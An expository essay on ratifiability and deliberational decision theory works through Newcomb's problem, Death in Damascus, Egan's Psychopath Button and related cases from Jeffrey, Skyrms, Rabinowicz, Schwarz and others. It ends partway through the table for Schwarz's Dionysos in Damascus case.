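# Ratifiability and Deliberational Decision Theory: Indecision and Self-Prediction in Rational Choice

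## Decisions that give evidence against themselves

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. Ratifiability and deliberational decision theory are two ideas in this field that address the same class of problems. In these problems, deciding on one act gives a person evidence about her situation that suggests another act would be better. Philosophers have discussed such cases since the late 1970s, mostly as a difficulty for causal decision theory, the view that a person should judge an act by what it would bring about.

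### Two ways of valuing an act

Decision theory relies mainly on two quantities. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A *utility* measures how much the agent, the person choosing, wants an outcome. To value an act, she lists the states the world might be in, finds the utility of the act's outcome in each, and averages these utilities, weighting each by her credence in that state.

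The problem lies in the probabilities used to weight each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to hold the probability of passing fixed when studying would raise it. Weighting each state by its probability *given the act* corrects this mistake, but that probability also reflects evidence that has nothing to do with the act's influence. An act can be evidence for a state it doesn't affect, just as one toss of a coin of unknown bias landing heads is evidence that the next will too, though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

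Evidential decision theorists accept the repair as it stands. They rank acts by *evidential expected value*:

V(A) = Σ P(K|A) u(A,K)

Here P(K|A) is the agent's credence in the state K on the condition that she does A, u(A,K) is the utility of doing A when K holds, and the sum runs over all the states. Causal decision theorists rank acts by *causal expected utility*:

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A,K)

The formula differs only in using P(K) instead of P(K|A), but the rule is sound only for states of a particular kind. In the version Lewis (1981) proposed in *Causal decision theory*, each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full account of how the outcomes the agent cares about depend on what she does. She has no influence over which hypothesis is true. For the student, one such hypothesis is that he would pass if he studied and fail if he did not. Studying can't make that hypothesis true or false, so he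 can weight it by his unconditional credence, P(K), and u(A,K) already includes the benefit of studying.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, shows what goes wrong when the states depend on the agent's choice. Harry is 90% confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox, and he must take one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins him $1 or loses him $2; a bet on the Red Sox wins him $2 or loses him $1. If the states are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the Yankees bet has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and the Red Sox bet −0.7, so the Yankees bet is better. If the states are instead "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet has the better payoff in both (2 against 1, and −1 against −2), so it comes out ahead whatever his credences are. The second pair of states is unsuitable because which of them holds depends on how he bets.

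### Newcomb's problem

U and V agree for most decisions. In 1969 Robert Nozick published the standard case where they disagree, which he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. Nozick used sums of a thousand and a million dollars; Arntzenius uses smaller ones, which make the arithmetic easier. Mary can take box A alone or both boxes A and B. Box B holds $1. A predictor has already put $10 in box A if he expected her to take A alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Mary thinks he is 90% reliable whichever choice she makes, and she values each dollar at one unit of utility.

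| | $10 in box A | Box A empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take A alone | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | 11 | 1 |

Taking A alone is strong evidence that the $10 is there, so V(A alone) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Taking both is strong evidence that it is not, so V(both) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. The evidential theorist therefore takes one box. For the causal theorist, the two columns are the dependency hypotheses, because Mary cannot affect whether the money is in the box. If p is her credence that it is there, then U(A alone) = 10p and U(both) = 10p + 1, so taking both is better by 1 whatever the value of p.

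People who take one box predictably end up richer on average, which defenders of one-boxing regard as close to decisive. Causal theorists usually reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and Arntzenius adds a case in which causal theorists end up richer. Before each of a long series of baseball bets, on the terms that Harry had, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win or lose her next bet. An evidential theorist who hears that she will win compares winning $2 on the Red Sox with winning $1 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she compares losing $1 on the Red Sox with losing $2 on the Yankees. Either way she bets on the Red Sox, and if the Yankees win nine games in ten, she loses an average of 70 cents per bet. A causal theorist who keeps to the states "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win" always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. So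 average winnings do not settle the dispute in favour of either theory.

Arntzenius's main argument against the evidential rule is that it lets an agent foresee that her preference will reverse. Suppose Mary types her choice into a computer and then looks inside the boxes before anyone pays her. If she sees $10 in box A, taking both is worth 11 to her and taking A alone is worth 10; if she sees nothing, the values are 1 and 0. Either way, she will then prefer taking both, even by the evidential rule, and she knew that before she looked. Arntzenius thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee such a reversal when the only change is that she learns something. She would take the advice of a friend who shared her values and knew more than she did, and her later self is in the same position as that friend. He calls the principle that an act's present value should equal the value the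 agent expects it to have for her once she has more evidence Weak Desire Reflection. The causal theorist satisfies it in Newcomb's problem, but he goes on to argue, using a different example, that causal theorists also have a problem with foreseeable regret.

### Death in Damascus

The first well-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which took it from an old tale that Somerset Maugham had retold in a 1933 play. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

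To turn the tale into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper give Death an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city he will be in. He knows all this, and that nothing he does now will change the entry. There are two dependency hypotheses, that the book lists Damascus and that it lists Aleppo. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, going to Aleppo is worth his credence that the book lists Damascus, and staying in Damascus is worth his credence that it lists Aleppo.

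Suppose the book is right 90% of the time whichever city he ends up in, and the man begins 70% confident that he will stay in Damascus. His credence that the book names Damascus is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so Aleppo is worth 0.66 to him and Damascus 0.34. He resolves to ride to Aleppo. Once he is sure that he will be there, his credence that the book names Aleppo rises to 0.9, so staying is worth 0.9 and going 0.1. If he changes his mind, the same thing happens in the other direction. As Armendt (2019) describes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, he can go back and forth like this with no new information except what comes from his own deliberation.

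This is *decision instability*, in which settling on any option gives the agent reason to prefer another. The evidential theorist avoids this problem here but gets little guidance, since V is 0.1 for both cities.

### The Psychopath Button

The man in Damascus faces a symmetrical choice, and it is easy to feel that nothing he does could be much of a mistake. Andy Egan's "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory" (2007) contains a case without that symmetry. "Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths" (Williamson 2019) counts it as the most prominent of the instability cases brought against causal decision theory. Arntzenius puts numbers on Egan's case. Johnny has a button that would kill all psychopaths. He wants them dead, but he wants much more to stay alive himself, and he may be a psychopath without knowing it.

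| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −100 | 10 |
| Do not push | 0 | 0 |

His credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01. He also thinks that hardly anyone but a psychopath would push such a button: his credence that he is one is 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he does not. Pushing would not *make* him a psychopath, so the columns are dependency hypotheses and the causal theorist weights them by Johnny's credences as they stand:

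U(push) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

Not pushing is worth 0, so he decides to push. Suppose that he is now certain that he will, and has not yet done it. His credence that he is a psychopath goes up to 0.9, and the same formula gives:

U(push) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

(Arntzenius prints −80, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect his argument.) Not pushing is still worth 0, so it is now much better than pushing. But if Johnny becomes certain that he won't push the button, he can also be certain that he isn't a psychopath, and pushing is then worth 10.

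Johnny values pushing at 8.9 largely because he is nearly sure that he is not the sort of person who would do it. If his credence in being a psychopath is 0.01 overall, 0.9 given pushing and 0 given not pushing, then his credence that he will push must be 0.01/0.9, or 1 in 90. The average of the two later values of pushing, weighted by his chances of arriving at them, is 1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10 = 8.9, exactly the present value. Unlike Mary, Johnny therefore does not violate Weak Desire Reflection. His valuation is correct on average, but the value is −89 in exactly the case where he pushes.

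In a passage Armendt quotes, Egan says that it is irrational to press the button, because a person should not choose the option that she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Pushing is also irrational under the evidential rule, since V(push) is −89 from the start. Arntzenius says that he has no strong intuition about the act itself, and that he can see a causal theorist insisting on pushing, since pushing is only evidence of psychopathy, much as taking both boxes is only evidence of an empty box. He objects instead that Johnny will regret either decision as soon as he takes account of having made it, and can foresee that he will.

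### Why Newcomb's problem is stable

Mary's decision to take both boxes is also bad news for her. Once she has made it, she should be 90% confident that box A is empty. She may well be sorry about that, but she has no reason to change her mind, because taking both is better by 1 whether box A is empty or full. Armendt notes that when the causal rule guides deliberation in Newcomb's problem, the agent can grow more and more confident that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

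Subtracting the value of one option from the value of the other shows how the problems differ. In Newcomb's problem, U(both) − U(A alone) is always 1. In Death in Damascus, U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus) is the man's credence that the book names Damascus minus his credence that it names Aleppo, which can be positive or negative. For the button, if q is Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath, U(push) − U(not push) is 10 − 110q, which is positive when q is below 1/11 and negative above it. Instability requires this sensitivity to credence, but sensitivity is not enough. Whether to carry an umbrella depends on the probability of rain, yet the decision is stable because deciding to carry one is no evidence about the weather. For a decision to be unstable, each act must also be evidence for the hypotheses under which the other act does better, and that evidence must be strong enough to reverse the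 ranking.

The same pattern appears in the earlier baseball case, where a perfect predictor tells a causal theorist that he will lose his next bet. If he is sure that he will back the Yankees, he can infer that the Red Sox will win, and he should switch, but if he is sure that he will back the Red Sox, he can infer that the Yankees will win. Arntzenius avoids this by assuming, in a footnote, that the bettor has no credences about which bet he will place. The assumption is convenient for that argument, but Arntzenius does not make it about Johnny, whose difficulty consists in drawing conclusions from his own decision.

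Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, describes two ways of taking such conclusions into account. The first is to test each option on the supposition that the agent chooses it, and to require that it still come out best. An option that passes is *ratifiable*, or, as Skyrms (1990) informally puts it in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, "optimal if chosen". In the second, the agent becomes somewhat more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better, then re-evaluates her options, and repeats this until her beliefs settle. Skyrms worked out this second approach in detail, and Arntzenius calls it deliberational decision theory.

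## The ratifiability test and the gap between deciding and acting

Richard Jeffrey, who set out a leading version of evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), introduced the idea of testing an option on the supposition that one has chosen it. According to Rabinowicz's critical essay in Swedish, *Om ratifikationismen* (1985), Jeffrey at first assumed that if a person is sure her act has no influence on a state, then the act is no evidence about that state either. On that assumption, P(K|A) equals P(K) for every such state K, and the evidential and causal rules can't disagree. Newcomb's problem, with Mary and her two boxes, is a counterexample to this assumption.

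By the second edition, in 1983, Jeffrey had come to think that Mary should take both boxes. But he had designed his theory to do without causal notions, and he wanted to reach the two-box answer inside it. Sobel, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, classes such proposals as conservative revisions, which aim at the causal theorist's answers while staying true to the evidential spirit of the original. (They differ from the "tickle defence", on which the agent's awareness of her own inclinations already gives her the evidence that her act would.)

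Jeffrey started from the idea that a final decision is usually as good a sign of the state of the world as the act that follows it. Once Mary has finally decided to take box A alone, taking it gives her no further evidence about the state of the world. So Jeffrey told the agent to compare all her possible acts on the supposition that she has made a particular final decision. On his informal definition, a decision is ratifiable if the act decided on has the highest estimated desirability, calculated with the probabilities she thinks she would have after finally deciding on it. His maxim was to make ratifiable decisions.

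### Skyrms's formula

Jeffrey gave no formal definition, so Skyrms supplied one. It uses the causal expected utility of one act on the supposition of another:

U(B|A) = Σ P(K|A) u(B,K)

This is what B would be worth to the agent if she learned that she was going to do A and adjusted her credences in the dependency hypotheses to match. An act A is ratifiable if and only if

U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A) for every alternative B

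Both sides of the comparison use weights conditional on the supposed act A, so B affects the comparison only through its utilities. U(A|A) is the same sum as V(A), the evidential expected value of A. The rivals' scores are not their evidential values, because the evidential rule would use weights conditional on each rival instead.

For Mary, whose predictor is 90% reliable, the numbers are these:

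| | Value of taking A alone | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing she takes A alone | 9 | 10 |
| Supposing she takes both | 1 | 2 |

An evidential theorist compares the 9 at the top left with the 2 at the bottom right and takes only box A. The ratifiability test compares the numbers within each row. Taking only A fails the test because, supposing Mary chooses it, taking both boxes is worth 10 and taking only A is worth 9. Taking both passes because, supposing she chooses that, it is worth 2 and taking only A is worth 1.

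In Death in Damascus, with an appointment book that is right 90% of the time, neither city passes:

| | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing he goes to Aleppo | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Supposing he stays in Damascus | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Johnny's button gives the same result: each of his options looks worse than the other on the supposition that he chooses it.

The test's result does not depend on how likely the agent thinks each act is, as long as her credences in the states *given* the acts stay fixed. Joyce (2009) shows this in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* with another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion. You have a gun aimed at a bad king. You may have a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot but also makes their hands tremble, so they miss. Shooting is worth −10 with the lesion and 10 without it, and refraining is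 worth 0. If L is the hypothesis that you have the lesion, shooting is worth 10 − 20P(L). Your credence in L is 0.3, so shooting is currently worth 4, but the test does not use this credence. Shooting is ratifiable only if P(L|shoot) is at most ½, and refraining only if P(L|refrain) is at least ½. In Joyce's version these are 0.75 and 0.125, so neither act is ratifiable.

### Two frameworks in one test

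Skyrms points out that neither of the two classical frameworks for decision theory contains every part of the formula. In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act is a function from states to consequences, and only states have probabilities, so P(K|A) doesn't exist. In Jeffrey's theory, acts and states are both propositions with probabilities, so P(K|A) exists, but nothing marks out some propositions as states beyond the agent's influence. Someone has to decide which propositions those are before applying the test. This takes causal judgement about which propositions the agent can make true if she pleases, and which lie outside her influence and, together with her act, determine what she gets.

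The choice of states matters. If Harry took "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" as his states, the worse bet, on the Red Sox, would pass the test whatever his credences were.

The test depends on causal notions, which defeats Jeffrey's original purpose of getting the causal theorist's answer without them. Skyrms concludes that anyone who has the division into acts and states can more simply maximise causal expected utility, without using ratifiability. He still thinks the idea is useful in other ways, because it raises questions about equilibrium, self-knowledge and the course of deliberation that the older theories did not address.

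He also proves that the test is safe in one sense. Suppose an agent picks a ratifiable act A and becomes certain that she will do it, by conditioning on that fact. Her new credence in each K is then her old P(K|A), so the act that was best on the supposition that she would do it is now best outright. The result also holds for gradual deliberation if P(K|A) changes continuously and A stays ratifiable over the last stretch before she acts.

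Jeffrey would have done better with the stronger claim that the evidential and causal values of the options agree by the moment of action, since an evidential theorist would then only have to wait. Skyrms refutes this claim with a case he calls the Nice Demon. A predictor whom the agent trusts completely rewards her for doing what he predicted, with 1 if it was Act 1 and 2 if it was Act 2. As long as she is at all unsure what she will do, the evidential values are V(Act 1) = 1 and V(Act 2) = 2. Suppose she settles on Act 1. She is then certain that the demon predicted it, so the causal values are U(Act 1) = 1 and U(Act 2) = 0. The evidential values therefore favour Act 2 until she becomes certain, at which point the causal values favour Act 1. V(Act 2) is then undefined, because it depends on probabilities conditional on Act 2, which now has probability zero.

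### What the agent supposes

Skyrms's formula uses the same letter for the act and for what the agent supposes. Jeffrey had to separate the two because of zero probabilities. In his version, the agent supposes that she has *decided* to do A and leaves open what she then does.

Write D(A) for the final decision to do A. Jeffrey values a rival act B, given that decision, as

Σ P(K | B and D(A)) u(B,K)

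The weights here are conditional on "B and D(A)", meaning that the agent decides on A and does B. If deciding on A and doing A were the same thing, this would be impossible for every B other than A, and the weights would be undefined. There would be nothing to compare A with, so the decision would be neither ratifiable nor unratifiable. Jeffrey therefore assumed that for any two options there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that the agent finally decides on one and does the other.

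Rabinowicz doubts that this is always so. People do fail to carry out their decisions, but a *final* decision is by definition one that the agent won't revise. It is hard to see how someone who has finally decided to stay at home this evening could go to the cinema instead without changing his mind. Skyrms's formula doesn't depend on such failures, because B never appears among its conditions. It requires only that the agent give A some positive credence.

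Jeffrey's version also depends on *screening off*, which requires that the act give no further evidence about the state once the decision is given. If Mary has decided on box A alone, her credence that it holds the $10 must be 0.9 whether she takes that box or slips and takes both. Taking one box is then worth 9 to her and taking both is worth 10, as in the first table, so the decision to take one box fails the test. In general, screening off lets us replace P(K | B and D(A)) with P(K | D(A)), which gives Skyrms's formula with the decision in place of the act.

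Screening off fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma played against a clone, a case that Bas van Fraassen found and Jeffrey reported in the 1983 edition. In the ordinary dilemma, two prisoners choose separately whether to confess. With Rabinowicz's utilities, each gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor gets 3 and the other gets 0. Confessing is therefore better by 1 whatever the other prisoner does. When the other prisoner is a clone, each prisoner's behaviour is strong evidence of the other's, although neither can influence the other.

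Suppose a prisoner has decided to stay silent and is therefore 90% confident that her clone will stay silent too. If the decision screens off the act, she keeps that credence even supposing she slips and confesses. Silence is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to her and confessing 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the decision fails the test, as a causal theorist would expect. But clones may also slip in the same way. Suppose that if she decided on silence and then confessed, she would be 90% confident that the clone had done the same. Confessing is now worth only 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the decision to stay silent passes. If the clone is as likely to match her after a decision to confess, that decision fails by the same figures. Jeffrey's test then gives the evidential answer, silence, which he introduced the test to avoid.

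Jeffrey accepted the objection and restricted his maxim to cases where screening off holds. The restriction is awkward for him because, as Skyrms notes, a correlation of this kind can easily remain if deliberation ends with the agent less than certain of her act. Jeffrey can't remove that uncertainty, because his probabilities are defined only if there is a small chance of a slip.

One could also close the gap by saying that an agent's options are themselves decisions. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, distinguishes an outer action, such as raising an arm, from the decision to do it and from the trying that connects them. In Mullen's example, Benny doesn't know that someone has strapped down his arm. He decides to raise it, his nerves fire and his muscles tighten, but the arm doesn't move. Mullen argues that an agent's options are typically decisions that she is certain she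 can make. Schwarz finds some arguments for a similar view convincing, and illustrates it with the man in Damascus. If the man decides on Aleppo, he will have to hire a horse, pack and tell his friends, and he may never arrive. These considerations matter to whether he should decide to go, but an evaluation of simply being in Aleppo could leave them out.

If options are decisions, Skyrms's formula still works, with A and B now standing for decisions, but Jeffrey's doesn't. Jeffrey would have to condition on the agent's finally deciding on A and also finally deciding on B, which is impossible even if the agent might fail to act as decided.

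### Ratifiability and stability

"Ratifiability" thus names two notions, which differ in the clone case. The decision to stay silent passes Jeffrey's test, but the act of staying silent fails Skyrms's. Supposing that she is silent, the prisoner is 90% confident that the clone is too, so confessing is worth 2.8 and silence 1.8. According to Skyrms, Rabinowicz reserves the word "stability" for the causal notion. Later writers mostly haven't followed him. Joyce calls an act "causally ratifiable" when it has maximal causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably chosen it, and Schwarz uses plain "ratifiable" in much the same sense.

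The causal notion can also be stated as a counterfactual about what the agent, having decided on A, thinks would happen if she did B instead. She can judge this even when she is sure that she won't do B, so this formulation doesn't require any chance of a slip between deciding and acting. William Harper defined ratifiability with such a counterfactual, and Skyrms holds that Harper's definition is equivalent to his own if the counterfactual has sensible truth conditions in terms of the states. For those conditions in games, Skyrms refers the reader to the economist Hyun Song Shin, who gave the counterfactuals an explicit semantics and also wrote a paper separating two notions of ratifiability.

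Even where screening off holds and the two notions coincide, passing the test is different from having the highest causal expected utility now. Rabinowicz shows this with two travellers, X and Y, who want to meet and can't communicate. Each has reached a fork and can go left, straight on or right. They meet if both go straight on, where there is a heavy toll, or if one goes left and the other right. The left-hand road is the more comfortable. These are X's utilities, and Y's are analogous:

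| | Y goes left | Y goes straight on | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight on | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The travellers are psychological twins who have usually done the same thing in such situations, and have mostly gone left. Rabinowicz specifies only that X thinks it likely that Y will go left, and very likely that Y will do whatever X decides to do. Suppose X's credences for Y going left, straight on and right are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and he is 90% confident that Y will match him whatever he decides. On these credences, going right is worth 0.7, going left 0.3 and going straight on −0.4, so he maximises causal expected utility by going right. But going right fails the ratifiability test, because if he supposes that he has decided to go right, he expects Y to go right as well, and going left looks far better. Going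 left fails too, because if he supposes that he has decided on it, he expects Y to go left, and going right looks far better. Going straight on passes, because if he supposes that he has decided on it, it is worth 0.4 and neither alternative can be worth more than 0.2.

Rabinowicz argues that the two rules use credences from different times. Simple maximising uses the credences X has before he chooses, and ratifiability uses the ones he would have afterwards. If both travellers maximise, they will miss each other, whereas if both make the ratifiable choice, they will pay the toll and meet. Rabinowicz replies that Jeffrey's maxim has the same problem in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where it leads both prisoners to confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

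Rabinowicz takes more seriously the objection that X, after deciding to go right, would be convinced that he was about to miss Y. He replies that X now thinks Y will go left, and knows that his own choice can't change where Y goes. So X now regards the belief he would have after deciding as reasonable but false, and has no reason to base his choice on it.

This answer works only if X is entitled to hold his present opinion of Y fixed while he considers each of his own choices. The causal rule requires this, but a defender of ratifiability disputes it. X thinks Y will probably go left, but he also thinks that if he is in fact going to decide on the right-hand road, Y is 90% likely to take it too. He therefore expects the later belief to be true in nine out of ten of the situations in which he would come to hold it. Rabinowicz says that he has no conclusive argument for either principle. In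 the longer version of his essay he allowed that stability gives an agent at least some reason to choose an option, but Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, withdraws this and holds that such considerations give no reasons for or against anything.

### Jeffrey's change of mind

Jeffrey himself later gave up his ratifiability maxim. In *Decision*, a chapter that looks back on his earlier work, he says that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". He had recast it in papers of 1988 and 1993, where he still treated Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem with two-boxing as the right answer. In the chapter he drops that view too and argues that Newcomb problems are not decision problems.

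His argument starts from how credences move during deliberation. In an ordinary decision, the agent's credence in an act goes up or down as she makes up her mind, and her credences in outcomes follow, while the probability of each outcome *given* each act stays fixed. Jeffrey takes this constancy, which he calls rigidity, as the mark of treating the act as a cause. Newcomb problems, he says, come with too much information for it. They specify how likely each state is given each act, and also how likely each act is given each state. Together these settle how likely the acts are. For Mary, the odds that she will take box A alone are

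P(alone)/P(both) = [P(alone|full) × P(full|both)] / [P(both|full) × P(full|alone)]

where "full" means that box A holds the $10. If she thinks that 90% of the people who face a full box take it alone, and the predictor is 90% reliable whichever choice she makes, the right-hand side is (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1. She must be exactly 50% confident that she will take one box, before she has thought about it and for as long as all those figures stand. Nothing is left for deliberation to move.

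Jeffrey's main example is a smoker who accepts the hypothesis, defended by the statistician R. A. Fisher in the 1950s, that a gene inclines people to smoke and separately gives them cancer. With the bad form of the gene, a smoker has a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer; with the good form, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. This smoker is 30% confident that she has the bad form. Cancer is then 9.3% likely given that she continues and 2.5% likely given that she quits, and quitting is more desirable by 1.8 units. But if she became certain which form she had, cancer would be equally likely whether she continued or quit, and continuing would be more desirable, by 4.2 units with the bad form and 4.96 with the good. Only the probabilities given the gene stay fixed, so by Jeffrey's criterion the gene is the cause and her act is only a symptom.

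Jeffrey further concludes that neither continuing nor quitting is an option for her, because she can't regard either as something she is able to settle on. Even if she knew her genes, her credence that she would continue would be 0.9 or 0.5, never close to 1 or 0. She is finding out which of two chances of continuing she already has. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's print of a staircase that climbs in a loop back to its own foot, which makes sense step by step but not as a whole.

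The inference from the gene's statistics to the smoker's lack of options is open to doubt. It assumes that the 50% rate of quitting among people like her still fixes her credence that she will quit, even after she has resolved to throw the cigarettes away. She may reasonably think that her resolution is better evidence than the rate. Jeffrey also denies that she faces a decision, yet he agrees with the causal theorist about what she should do, saying that she would be foolish to quit, or to try to, and that continuing is wiser.

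## When no option passes the test, or several do, or only a bad one

Jeffrey's maxim was to make ratifiable decisions. It works smoothly when exactly one option is ratifiable, as taking both boxes is for Mary. Other problems have no ratifiable option, or several, or only one that looks disastrous. This section uses Skyrms's causal version of the test.

### No ratifiable option

Strict ratificationism makes ratifiability a necessary condition of rational choice. The man in Damascus and Johnny with his button then have no rational choice open to them, since all their options fail. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, lists this verdict, a rational dilemma, among four possible responses. Another is to apply the requirement only where some option can meet it, so that decision theory is silent about the remaining problems and nothing in them is either permitted or forbidden. It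 might also be indeterminate whether the man may go to Aleppo. Or there might be a fallback rule for choosing among options that fail. (Schwarz has in mind problems in which staying undecided is no solution either, but anyone who applies the test only to acts needs some such response.)

A verdict of dilemma, silence or indeterminacy treats all the failing options alike, even though some may be plainly worse than others. Suppose the man in Damascus could also drink a poison that is certain to kill him. Drinking it is unratifiable because, supposing he drinks it, at least one of the cities still offers him a fair chance of survival. So all three of his options fail, yet nobody would think that he might as well drink the poison. A defender of the dilemma can reply that some irrational choices are worse than others, but that reply requires a way of ranking them, which a fallback rule provides.

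Schwarz wants decision theory to give an answer even when no option is ratifiable, because he would like it to be an instruction for building an ideal agent, and an instruction without an answer leaves the agent with nothing to do. In an earlier post, he is less worried about such gaps, and points out that every existing formulation of decision theory fails to answer some problems, such as those where expected utility is undefined.

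The simplest fallback is to maximise causal expected utility by the agent's present credences. Rabinowicz recommends this, and Skyrms thinks that an agent who can see that her problem has no ratifiable option "may as well forget about ratifiability" and do the same, whatever regrets she anticipates. His example is the Mean Demon, who penalises the agent for doing what he predicted:

| | Demon predicted Act 1 | Demon predicted Act 2 |
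|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

If the agent thinks the two predictions equally likely, Act 1 is worth −25 and Act 2 is worth −50, so she should do Act 1. If she is 80% confident that the demon predicted Act 1, the values are −40 and −20, so she should do Act 2. When she trusts the demon completely, she is exactly as confident that he predicted Act 1 as she is that she will do it. The fallback therefore has the odd result that she should do Act 1 unless she is already fairly confident that she will.

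Egan considers a different fallback as part of a rule he calls lexical ratificationism. The rule ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, and orders the options within each group by evidential expected value. Under this rule, the Mean Demon's victim should do Act 1 whatever her present credences are, since V(Act 1) is −50 and V(Act 2) is −100. In the best-known case of instability, Johnny should leave the button alone because V(push) is −89, but under Rabinowicz's fallback he should push it because pushing is worth 8.9 by his present credences. Paul Weirich, who had written on decision instability in 1985, also proposed a hierarchical rule in 1988, one that combines two kinds of expected utility.

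A causal theorist has reason to distrust the evidential fallback, as a case from Schwarz shows. An agent may open a black box or a white one, after an almost perfect predictor has filled them with these amounts in dollars:

| | Predicted black | Predicted white |
|---|---|---|
| Open black | 2 | 1,000 |
| Open white | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Neither choice is ratifiable. The black box has the higher evidential value, about $2 against $1 for the white box. But an agent who reaches for the black box is almost certain that the white one contains a million dollars. Her belief is justified and true, and an adviser who had looked inside both boxes would tell her to open the white one. Schwarz thinks that opening the black box is as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He doesn't recommend the white box either, since an agent who has decided on it knows that the black one holds a thousand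 dollars. He concludes that she should remain undecided. This view depends on what it means to be undecided.

### Several ratifiable options

The Nice Demon pays the agent 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, but only if he predicted her act correctly. Both acts are ratifiable, because whichever one she supposes she will do, the other is worth nothing. The test gives no reason to prefer Act 2, although she is certain to get twice as much if she chooses it.

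Schwarz describes two ways of choosing among ratifiable options. The agent could take the one with the highest causal expected utility by her present credences, or the one that is worth most on the supposition that she chooses it. The second quantity is the option's evidential value. In Skyrms's version of the Nice Demon, the agent starts out 90% confident that the demon predicted Act 1. Act 1 is then worth 0.9 and Act 2 only 0.2, so present utility favours Act 1, while evidential value favours Act 2. (Letting her beliefs settle gradually needn't help, since an agent who starts out confident of Act 1 can end up certain of it.)

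The trouble with using present utility here is that it can bind an agent to her own initial guess about what she will do. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, illustrates this with a friendlier version of Death in Damascus. A fairy godmother has left a cake, worth 10, in the city where she expected the agent to go. She is right 90% of the time if the agent goes to Damascus and 60% of the time if he goes to Aleppo. If *a* is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, then

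U(Aleppo) = 1 + 5*a*

U(Damascus) = 9 − 5*a*

Both cities are ratifiable, but Aleppo has the higher present utility whenever *a* is above 0.8. If *a* is 0.85, the rule requires him to go to Aleppo. But he is free to form the intention of going to Damascus, which would lower *a* and make Damascus the required choice. Gallow relies on the principle that if a first step is permissible now, and a second will be permissible once he has taken the first, then it is permissible now to take both in turn. By this principle, he may form the intention and then go to Damascus, yet the rule counts going there as irrational.

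The rule's verdict also depends on how finely the agent divides his options. With one road to each city and equal credence in both, Aleppo is worth 3.5 and Damascus 6.5. If five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one leads to Damascus, and he gives each road the same credence, then *a*, his credence that he will go to Aleppo, is 5/6 and Aleppo comes out slightly ahead. Gallow thinks no reasonable theory would let extra copies of an option change the ranking of the others.

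Evidential value avoids both problems, and because it compares only ratifiable options, it doesn't lead Mary to take one box. But it can still favour an option for the wrong reason. Suppose a demon pays 3 to an agent who does Act 1 when he predicted it, pays 1 to an agent who does Act 2 when he predicted that, and gives an extra 5 to anyone he expects to do Act 2, whatever she then does. If the agent does Act 1, as predicted, she gets 3 and would have got nothing from Act 2. If she does Act 2, as predicted, she gets 6 and would have got 5 from Act 1. Both acts pass, and evidential value favours Act 2 by 6 to 3. But Act 2 does nothing to bring about 5 of those 6 units. A causal theorist who disregards the money already in Mary's box A should disregard those 5 units too.

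### A ratifiable option that looks terrible

Rabinowicz's two travellers could ratify only the straight road with the heavy toll. In Schwarz's Dionysos in Damascus, the only ratifiable option is much worse. A man can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which he will do. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he is waiting in that city to involve the man in a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god, Alastor, is waiting in Homs to torture the man savagely if he comes.

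| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

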